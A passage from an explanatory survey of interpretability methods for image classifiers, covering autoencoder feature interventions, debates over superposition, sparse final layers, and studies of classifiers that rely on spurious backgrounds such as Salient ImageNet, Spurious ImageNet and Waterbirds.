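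Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tried changing a feature and looking at the result. They multiply one feature's code by a number γ and add only the resulting change to the patch's vector h:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z_k × d_k

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separately trained decoder then turns the altered vectors back into an image. The decoded images can help distinguish properties that usually occur together. If a feature is active on spotted feathers, the photographs that activate it most can't show whether it responds to the presence of spots or to their density, but the decoded images may show which of the two changes.

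To measure the benefit, the researchers took 1,000 features for each combination of network and dataset. For each feature, they chose five pairs of photographs that the network represented similarly but that differed strongly in the feature's activation. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick the photograph in each pair with the higher activation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives results for the DINOv3 network on two datasets, and the average over two networks and four datasets.

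| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top photographs and decoded changes | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and bottom photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| All photographs and decoded changes | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Decoded changes added about one percentage point on average, while photographs that barely activate the feature added five. On ImageNet with DINOv3, the decoded images made the predictions worse. Some of what appears in these images may come from the decoder, a weakness they share with feature visualisations that rely on a learned image model. The test also left out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, which are the features someone would most want to understand in a classifier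 that recognises wolves by the snow.

Even with the best evidence, the evaluator was wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. The pairs were deliberately hard, so this doesn't mean that the descriptions were wrong that often. But a description that can't be used to tell similar photographs apart is of limited use for explaining why a network classified them differently.

Li asked whether a feature belongs to the vision network or only to one training run of the autoencoder. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points learn different features. Li paired each feature with the one in the other autoencoder whose direction was most similar, making sure that no feature had two partners. Removing each of the two separately gave two changes in the network's final output, δ and δ′. The error is

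Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

summed over the test images. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25. A second change that points the same way as the first but is only half as large just passes.

Across three combinations of network, layer and number of features, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches. Many learned features reflect something stable in the network, but in the worst case 88% of removals had a different effect after retraining the autoencoder. A pair with similar directions can still fail because the two features are active on different parts of an image. One feature might also correspond to several in the other autoencoder. Passing doesn't prove that the network uses the feature as a unit. The merged whiskers-and-ears feature would probably reappear in every run, because the same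 photographs and penalty produce it.

A more basic problem is that autoencoders can score about as well on random networks as on trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights, a check like the one Adebayo and colleagues had applied to heat maps. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models' on reconstruction and on how accurately descriptions predicted their activations. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

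One possible explanation is that the input is made of sparse features, such as individual words, and a random network preserves them. The researchers did find that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. The usual scores don't capture this difference. So a good description score shows that a feature is easy to describe, but not that training produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists similar false positives for probes, heat maps and even causal analyses, and recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

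### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of the car circuit that *Zoom In* made famous. For the car feature to be in superposition, some later unit would have to recover it from the dog units, as max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1) does in the two-unit example. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 combines the dog units this way, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

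Under the new interpretation, the supposed dog units respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, including both dogs and cars, as 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay. ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars, so the search behind a feature visualisation tended to settle on a dog. 高 also reports that 4e:55 responds to V shapes, including pointed fox faces, flames and the fronts of some cars, and that round shapes suppress it. Cammarata's team reached this view by keeping the visualisations closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and by also looking at what suppresses each unit.

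These interpretations lead to different predictions from the old ones. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, a plain V on a white background should activate it, and a round cat face should not. If the dog units detect objects facing the camera, they should respond weakly to the same dogs in profile. Olah and colleagues used such artificial images to confirm that certain InceptionV1 units detect curves. If 4e:55 does detect V shapes, we also need to explain why *Zoom In* lists cat legs among the things that activate it.

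Cammarata blames the confusing last layer on InceptionV1's architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and on weak tools that made those layers look even worse. As the main evidence, Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable after retraining with later improvements in network design, using the same training data and model size. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers, so a fresh training run alone doesn't explain the change.

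This comparison shows that architecture matters, but it doesn't rule out superposition in InceptionV1. If a poor design left InceptionV1 with fewer usable units, superposition would also lead to more mixing. Varying the network's size is a better test, because under superposition unrelated features should share units when there are too few units. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Smaller networks had units for broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate units for specific cars. This counts against the original theory, although smaller networks may also compute fewer features and so need fewer units.

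In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut an early layer, mixed3b, from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network. All ten units were still readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. But an early layer is a poor place to look for superposition, because *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts compression for features that are usually absent, and curves and edges appear in almost every photograph. Repeating the experiment on a late layer, where a unit may respond to one kind of animal, would be more informative.

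### What counts as one job

For units that still seem to mix unrelated things, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts by responding to one pattern and spreads step by step to related ones. In one illustration, a unit begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, then extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. The mixture isn't arbitrary if each step is reasonable, but a long enough chain of reasonable steps could connect almost any two things. The idea is testable only if someone predicts the next step before seeing it, or records the unit during training and shows that it began responding to the patterns in the proposed order.

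When reading a feature vector, how a unit came to respond to two things may matter less than the fact that it does. Whether the rapeseed-and-broccoli unit grew step by step or stored two unrelated features, a high activation doesn't show which plant is in the photograph. But if 4e:55 really detects V shapes, its activation has one clear meaning that researchers had missed.

The percentage of units judged readable depends on which activations are counted. Cammarata acknowledges this for language models, where the share of neurons with one job changes with the treatment of weak activations and with what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In a penultimate layer, weak activations can add up. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on 1% of photographs, 1 on another 50%, and 0 on the rest. The strong activations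 supply only a sixth of the unit's total contribution to a class's logit across the collection. Someone who looked only at the images with the strongest activations could describe that sixth perfectly and call the unit readable.

It also matters who judges whether a neuron is interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and "easily interpretable" is a looser standard than predicting activations. Earlier experiments that used prediction gave less encouraging results. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants did slightly worse on the most modern networks than on InceptionV1, and the names that Oikarinen and colleagues tested matched the activations of ResNet-50's units only weakly.

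Both results show that a unit can look clear even when people predict its activations poorly, but neither directly refutes Cammarata. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from the whole network, while the 99% figure is for the last layer, and both experiments used the kinds of tools Cammarata considers inadequate. A fair comparison would take random last-layer units from the original and the retrained InceptionV1, hide which network each came from, and ask people to predict activations across the whole range.

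Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of one model's neuron activations raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, though it accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) shows that larger models need more neurons for each token, or piece of text, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. That makes a full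 explanation longer, but it doesn't necessarily make any single neuron harder to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that such results depend on the texts tested and asks for trials on gibberish and malicious prompts.

### The original network and its retrained version

Even if every unit in the retrained network is readable, the original InceptionV1 has different weights. Both networks learned from the same photographs, so finding a unit for snow in the retrained one would be a reason to check whether the original relies on snow. But it wouldn't show which of the original's 1,024 units respond to snow, or how much they add to the score for "wolf". Cammarata believes that the original's units also formed in understandable ways, but even if that's true, each unit would still need its own description.

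The result is more useful to someone who hasn't yet chosen a network. If a change of architecture makes the last layer readable without more data or a larger model, a developer could train and use the readable version. Each contribution to a class score would then come from a unit with a known meaning, provided the unit's description holds at the activations ordinary photographs produce. Developers already using a network would still need to test its units one by one.

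## ImageNet classifiers that rely on backgrounds: reading the final weights

Suppose ResNet-50 labels a photograph "hummingbird", and someone wants to know whether it relied on the bird or on the garden behind it. They could start by computing each unit's contribution to the hummingbird logit, sorting the results, and finding out what the top units respond to. The contributions are exact, but there are 2,048 of them, and the largest few may account for little of the score. If the ten largest were 0.3 each and the other 2,038 averaged 0.005, the top ten would supply only 23% of the total.

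It is also not obvious how many of the final weights to read. In *An interpretation of the final fully connected layer*, Siddhartha (2022) sorted the positive final weights of three ImageNet classes in two ResNets and a transformer. Most of the weights fell along a smooth curve, with no gap between a few important ones and the rest.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured how much a short list of features leaves out. They kept only the ten weights largest in magnitude for each class and set the others to zero. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. When they instead removed only those ten, accuracy was 55.2%. The top ten features are therefore a poor summary of the network, because it can correctly classify more than half of the photographs without them.

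### A final layer with few weights

Wong and colleagues' remedy is to keep the trained features and fit a new final layer to them, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. For a single output y, the new weights minimise

(1/2N) Σ_i (x_i · β + β₀ − y_i)² + λ × [ (1 − α)/2 × Σ_j β_j² + α × Σ_j |β_j| ]

Here x_i is the feature vector of image i, with each feature rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. N is the number of images, β the list of weights and β₀ the bias. The first part measures the prediction error. The second part, called the elastic-net penalty, grows with the size of the weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the squares and the absolute values of the weights. A network with many classes needs a classification loss in place of the squared error, but the penalty works the same way.

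The absolute values in the penalty produce the zeros. Suppose three uncorrelated features would have weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 without a penalty. With λ = 0.3 and α = 1, each weight moves 0.3 towards zero and stops if it reaches it, which leaves 0.7, 0.1 and 0. With α = 0, the penalty uses only the squares, and each weight shrinks by the same factor, to 0.77, 0.31 and 0.15. The squares are useful when two features are nearly identical, because the squared penalty is smaller when the two share the weight, so both stay on the list.

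The researchers fitted the layer at a series of λ values, from strong to weak, and chose the sparsest version whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. That version used about 20 to 30 features per class on ImageNet. The table also includes a ResNet-50 trained on ten kinds of scene, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Final layer | All features | Only the ten largest weights per class | All except those ten |
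|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten scenes, original | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten scenes, sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

In the original scene classifier, the top ten features alone do as well as the full set, but the other 2,038 do almost as well without them. A list of the top ten would therefore look complete even though the network barely depends on them. The sparse version does depend on them, since removing them reduces its accuracy to the level of guessing. The penalty also makes the weights less arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would still leave the predictions unchanged, but it would make many zero weights non-zero and so raise the penalty.

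To test whether people could predict the network's behaviour, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers visualisations of five features that the final layer uses for a class, along with their weights. Without knowing the class, the workers had to choose which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to it. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the correct photograph showed a different class, they still scored 57.3% with the sparse layer, so they were predicting the network's behaviour and not just recognising objects.

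This experiment used a robust ResNet-50, one trained on adversarially altered images. Visualisations of robust networks are usually much clearer, so people might do worse with an ordinary network. The robust network's sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so seeing five of them reveals more about the layer than it would if the layer used 2,048.

The researchers also tried using the sparse layer for debugging. For each photograph that the robust network misclassified, they found the feature that most favoured the wrong class over the right one. Setting that feature to zero corrected 26% of the errors. In a sample of these cases, workers who knew neither class said the feature's pattern was in the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. Many of the errors therefore had a visible cause, such as red tips that made an object look like maracas.

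In another test, workers looked for patterns shared by the photographs that most activated a feature and said whether each pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. The researchers then added some of these surroundings to other photographs. Adding a chain-link fence changed the sparse network's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". The original network's prediction changed in only some of these cases.

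The short list of weights explains the refitted network exactly, but it explains the original only as far as the two agree. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement, since two networks that are right on 74.0% and 72.2% of photographs could in principle both be right on as few as 46%. Even when they give the same answer, they may rely on different features.

One of the few measurements of how well findings about a sparse network carry over to the original comes from a language model. Wong and colleagues' sparse version of a toxic-comment filter appeared to treat words for religions and other identity groups as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse filter's output to non-toxic 74.4% of the time, and the original filter's output 62.2% of the time. The original had the same fault, but only this direct test could establish that. A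 developer can avoid having to check whether findings carry over by deploying the sparse network itself, which is about two points less accurate on ImageNet.

Newer methods such as *QPM* (2025), which *MonoQPM* (2026) builds on, shorten the list further by changing the features as well. QPM first trains a network with a loss that encourages diverse features. An optimisation step then selects a small set of features and typically assigns at most five to each class, with every weight either 0 or 1. Finally, QPM trains the features further while keeping the assignments fixed. The score for a class is then the sum of a few features. In one illustration, the Rottweiler and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog share some features. These cancel out when the two scores are compared, so the remaining features decide between the breeds. But because the features have changed, the explanation reveals even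 less about the network that training started from.

### Asking people whether a unit responds to the background

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) kept the final layer unchanged. To shorten the list of units, they averaged each unit's contribution to each class over the training photographs that the network assigned to that class. They examined the five units with the largest averages for each of 232 ImageNet classes, again in a robust ResNet-50.

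Five crowd workers judged each of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, heat maps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs altered to raise the activation further. They said whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class. This happened for 160 pairs in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units judged were spurious.

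Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 class-unit pairs were spurious, across 357 classes. The same unit can be spurious for one class and legitimate for another. For example, one unit that probably responds to mountains was spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex", but legitimate for "volcano" and "valley".

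Singla and Feizi checked whether the judgements held for more than five photographs. For each spurious unit, they took the class's 65 most strongly activating photographs and asked workers to compare the top five of these with the bottom five. In 152 of 160 cases, the workers said the heat maps highlighted the same thing. This supports the labels for strong activations, but 65 photographs are only 5% of a class's training set.

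The researchers then tested whether the highlighted regions mattered to an ordinary ResNet-50. They added random noise to one region at a time, weak enough that a person could still recognise the content. Without noise, the network recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks) in the test. Noise on any background region, such as the water, lowered that figure by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, at least one spurious region mattered at least 20% more than some region of the object.

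The drake result is striking, but the count of 34 classes is a lenient measure because it compares a class's most important background region with its least important object region. A drake's head may seem unimportant only because the body is enough to recognise the bird. Heat maps are also coarse, so noise aimed at the water can reach the bird's outline.

The counts are based on features found with a robust ResNet-50, so they may be too high for ordinary networks. Singla and colleagues later tested 42 networks and found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. The robust ResNet-50 may therefore depend on backgrounds more than an ordinary one does.

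To reduce this reliance, Singla and colleagues trained networks on images with noise added outside the object and penalized sensitivity to the pixels there. Accuracy rose by 12 points on photographs with noisy surroundings and by 0.6 on ordinary photographs. Some of the 12-point gain may come from training on the same kind of noise used in the test. The method also requires retraining the network on more than a million images with the object marked.

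Because human judges are expensive, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) replace them with a model such as CLIP in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their method compares the image patches that activate a unit most with written lists of valid and spurious concepts. It labels units that match neither list as unexpected, so an auditor knows where to look next. Like most automatic naming methods, it considers only the strongest activations.

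### Backgrounds that appear in only some photographs

A mean contribution can miss a background that appears in a minority of a class's photographs. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for what varies within a class. For every training photograph of the class, they computed ψ, the list of all contributions to the class's logit. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

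Each direction v_l has a length of 1 and makes its own contribution to the logit:

α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × [v_l · (ψ − ψ̄)]

logit = Σ_l α_l + (sum of the entries of ψ̄) + bias

where ψ̄ is the average of ψ over the class's training photographs. The last two terms are the same for every image, so the α values account exactly for how far an image's logit lies above or below the class average.

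Suppose a network has three units. Unit 1 responds to hummingbirds and contributes 3 to the "hummingbird" logit. Units 2 and 3 respond to bird feeders and contribute 1 each. If 15% of the hummingbird training photographs include a feeder, the mean contributions are 3, 0.15 and 0.15, so ranking by mean puts the feeder units far below the bird unit. But the bird unit's contribution is the same in every photograph, so the component with the most variation is the feeder direction, (0, 1, 1) rescaled to length 1.

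| Photograph | Contributions | Logit | Feeder component α | Logit after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | −0.3 | 3 |
| Hummingbird at a feeder | (3, 1, 1) | 5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Feeder only | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The last column shows SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues' proposed remedy. It subtracts a spurious component's α from the logit only when α is positive, so the feeder can no longer raise the score above the class average. This requires no retraining or additional labeled photographs.

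The analysis can miss a background that ranking by mean could find. If every training photograph of a class had the same background, that background would add little variation and might not produce a component of its own. The reverse can also happen. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the same network, the feeder did not show up in the top five units for "hummingbird" but did show up in the components.

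For the full search, they used their own robust ResNet-50. For each class, they generated a feature visualisation of each of the 128 most variable components, starting from a plain grey image, and kept the ten that the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if its visualisation mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training photographs with the highest α all contained that thing, and Grad-CAM highlighted it instead of the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes.

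### Testing on the background alone

To test these suspected features, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs of OpenImages for pictures that contained the feature but not the class object. They found feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. Four different networks assigned all of these pictures to the class of the missing object. Three of the four had ordinary training, so the problem isn't limited to robust networks. The researchers attribute it to the training photographs, which all four networks shared.

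They turned 100 of the features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each feature. They measured a network's dependence on a feature with the AUROC, the chance that the network assigns the class a higher probability for a random photograph of the class than for a random photograph of the background alone. A network that ignored the background should score close to 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over the 100 classes.

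| Network | AUROC | AUROC with SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4%, 56.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 81.2%, 81.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0%, 87.0% |

These scores overstate how often backgrounds mislead a network, because the researchers included a photograph only if at least two of their four networks had misclassified it. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, and the researchers also used components from it to rank the photographs, so its low score is partly a result of the selection.

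Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this problem in a small additional test by collecting ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without consulting any network. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the building scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". With SpuFix, the errors fell to three, four and none, or from 21 to 7 out of 30. The backgrounds were therefore often enough to determine the answer even in photographs that nobody had chosen for that effect, though three hand-picked classes can't show how common this is.

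SpuFix helps ordinary networks much less. To transfer it, the researchers find the direction in the other network's contributions that best tracks the original component across the training photographs. In the ordinary ResNet-50, SpuFix closed only 6% of the gap between the network's AUROC and a perfect score, compared with 36% in the robust network. The fix barely lowers accuracy, but it is unlikely to remove the dependence.

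Pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, helped ConvNeXt-L far more. Some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, are classes of their own in that collection, so training on it rewards the network for telling them apart from hummingbirds and flagpoles. The network still labelled over 70% of the test photographs of handwriting "quill", even though its AUROC for that class was 0.93. A high AUROC means only that photographs of real quills usually get a higher "quill" probability than those of handwriting; "quill" can still be the most probable class for the handwriting.

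### Why photographs without the object are stronger evidence

Crowd workers who label a unit as responding to the background establish roughly what activates it, and its mean contribution shows that it usually raises the logit. Neither shows that the unit determines the answer. The bird alone may have been enough to produce the answer, just as the original scene classifier still worked without its top ten features. The heat map could also be misleading, because an activation over the leaves may partly depend on the bird next to them. Neither possibility can explain the answer "hummingbird" for a photograph that contains no hummingbird.

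The lack of a correct class doesn't explain all of these errors. The classifier has to choose one of 1,000 classes, and "bird feeder" isn't among them, so "hummingbird" may be the closest answer available. But all four networks also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class, and they labelled photographs of fountains "fireboat" because of the water jets.

Removing the positive part of the spurious components with SpuFix eliminated two thirds of the errors in the small test, so those components were responsible for much of the effect. The wrong answers alone couldn't show this, because photographs of feeders differ from photographs of hummingbirds in many ways. Together, the background-only photographs and the intervention on the final layer are better evidence that the classifier uses these components than either would be alone.

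The test shows that a background can be enough to produce a label, but not that the network needs the background. A network that labels feeders "hummingbird" may still recognise every hummingbird in a forest. The noise test is more relevant to the opposite failure, where the network doesn't recognise a drake on grass.

*Corner Cases* (2025) comes closer to a controlled experiment because it removes the object from ImageNet photographs and fills the gap. A ConvNeXt network still predicted the missing object with high accuracy for several classes, including "snorkel", "gondola" and "volleyball". In the earlier searches, Wong and colleagues had linked "snorkel" to water, and Neuhaus and colleagues had linked "gondola" to buildings. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that any one of them created the effect.

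### Class weights as prototypes

All these methods use the final weights to find what matters for a class. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, found that a class's weight vector was a poor prototype, meaning a poor representation of a typical member in feature space. They tested a ResNet-34 on handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and 200 bird species. On each dataset, the average cosine between a class's weights and its own feature vectors was only about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees.

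Yet the directions of the weights separate classes very well. In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) classified ImageNet photographs by the cosine between the feature vector and each class's weights, ignoring biases and lengths. Across five networks, accuracy was between 0.5 and 1.0 points lower than with the ordinary final layer. They conclude that the weights are meaningful prototypes.

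The two results are consistent because a class's weight vector can be closer to the class's average feature vector than any other weight vector is, without being close to it. Suppose the average feature vectors are (3, 1, 1) for cats, (1, 3, 1) for dogs and (1, 1, 3) for cars. The average of the three is 5/3 in every coordinate, and subtracting it from the cat average gives a vector in the direction (2, −1, −1). If the cat weights point that way, their cosine with the cat average is 0.49, close to what Boubekki and Clemmensen measured. Their cosine with the dog and car averages is −0.25, so cats are still easy to identify.

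*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) makes the same subtraction before comparing weights with class averages. It studies neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which a class's weights line up with its average feature vector. Features that follow a ReLU can't be negative, so their overall average isn't zero and must be subtracted first. In the example, this makes the cosine exactly 1. A low cosine with the raw features is therefore not a sign that training failed, because the weights reflect what distinguishes a class from the others. In the example, unit 2 has a negative weight for "cat" even though the average cat activates it.

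For prototypes that resemble the data, Boubekki and Clemmensen replace the final layer with a method from *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023):

1. Compute the feature vectors of all the training images in a class.
2. Divide them into a chosen number of groups with k-means, an algorithm that places a centre in each group so that the vectors lie close to their nearest centre. The centres are the prototypes.
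3. Repeat this for every class, and assign a new image to the class of the nearest prototype.

With five prototypes per class, accuracy was 99.4% on the digits (the same as with the original layer), 85.6% on the objects (down from 86.1%) and 78.6% on the birds (down from 79.1%). The cosines between prototypes and their own class rose to between 0.79 and 0.93, depending on the dataset and the number of prototypes. An image's explanation is its nearest prototype, which people can inspect by looking at the training images around it. On ImageNet, one of the hummingbird prototypes might lie among photographs of feeders. However, Boubekki and Clemmensen did not test ImageNet, and they name large datasets as the method's main limitation.

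As with the sparse layer, the explanation applies to the new classifier. Distances to prototypes also depend on every direction in feature space, including those the original final layer ignores. For example, k-means with two prototypes would separate the toy network's indoor and outdoor cats, although the original layer gives both the same cat probability.

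## Waterbirds: information the network holds but does not use

Researchers have to discover which backgrounds matter in ImageNet, but they know this in advance for the Waterbirds dataset because its makers chose the backgrounds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. A classifier must label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background.

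| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every mismatched one. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way, and it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The average stays high despite these errors because it weights each group by its share of the training set, where mismatches are rare.

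Their remedy, group DRO, trains the whole network to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. On its own, this raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%, because a large network soon fits every training image and no group has much loss left to reduce. Preventing a perfect fit raised accuracy to 84.6% with a strong penalty on the weights and to 86.0% with early stopping.

### Retraining only the final layer

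Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, left the features alone and changed only how the network weighs them. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the usual way, starting from weights learned on ImageNet.
2. Discard its final linear layer.
3. Draw about 500 images from the validation set, with equal numbers from each of the four groups.
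4. Fit a new final layer to the feature vectors of these images, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Repeat with ten random draws and average the results.

The table compares the new layer with other methods. All of them except standard training use group labels, at least to choose their settings. These labels identify the background behind each bird.

| Method | How it works | Worst group | Average |
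|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Minimises the average loss | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Finds likely mismatches and gives them more weight in a second training run | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Finds likely mismatches and trains the features to disregard the difference | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Guesses the training images' group labels from a small labelled set | 89.0% | 92.2% |
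| Balanced subset | Trains the whole network on equal groups | 89.1% | not reported |
| Group DRO | Trains the whole network on the worst group's loss | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| New final layer | Keeps the features and refits the weights | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The average falls by about four points because the background is a useful clue when test images have the same mix as the training images. The starting figure of 74.9% depends heavily on training details. Across eight combinations of settings, the original networks scored between 24.1% and 76.5% on their worst group. With new final layers, they scored between 88.0% and 93.1%.

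The new layer receives only the old feature vectors, so these must already encode the type of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the original final layer gave too much weight to the background. They checked this by placing the test birds on a plain grey background, without retraining anything. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a normally trained network, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any mismatched images.

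They also found that the logits for a full image are roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. Suppose a duck adds 2 to the waterbird logit's lead over the landbird logit, and a forest subtracts 3. The network then answers "landbird" by a margin of 1 for a duck in a forest, and "waterbird" by a margin of 2 for the same duck on a grey background. If a new final layer cuts the forest's effect to −1, the network answers "waterbird" for the duck in the forest too.

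The original network does use the bird, but not enough. It gets most mismatched images right, whereas it would get almost all of them wrong if it ignored the bird completely. Networks also do not always favour backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to name the background instead, the bird became the misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with birds in the picture and 93.1% without them.

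### Where the bird features came from

A linear layer with 2,048 weights can fit almost any labels for 500 images, so its accuracy on those images would mean little. The figures above come from the separate test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The 500 images are also not enough on their own to train a network to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

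The useful features therefore came from earlier training, but not necessarily on Waterbirds. The researchers repeated the experiment with different training histories. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with few blond men, where the task is to recognise blond hair.

| Data that trained the features | Waterbirds, original layer | Waterbirds, new layer | CelebA, original layer | CelebA, new layer |
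|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset itself only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, features learned from ImageNet alone get within about four points of the best result, while features learned from Waterbirds alone do little better than guessing between two classes. Most of the information about the birds was therefore present before the network was trained on Waterbirds, so the result is weak evidence that training on misleading backgrounds still teaches a network about birds. CelebA supports that kind of claim better. Training on its 162,770 training images alone produced features from which a new layer could recognise hair colour in the worst group 85.0% of the time.

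### What retraining the final layer cannot fix

Some earlier studies reported that a new final layer helps even when the images used to fit it are as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested two explanations. The first was neural collapse, in which the training images of a class all end up with nearly the same feature vector, but this did not occur within normal training times on any of their four datasets. They then varied the proportion of mismatched images in each stage separately, keeping the amount of data fixed. A new layer generally helped only if its images were better balanced than those used to train the network.

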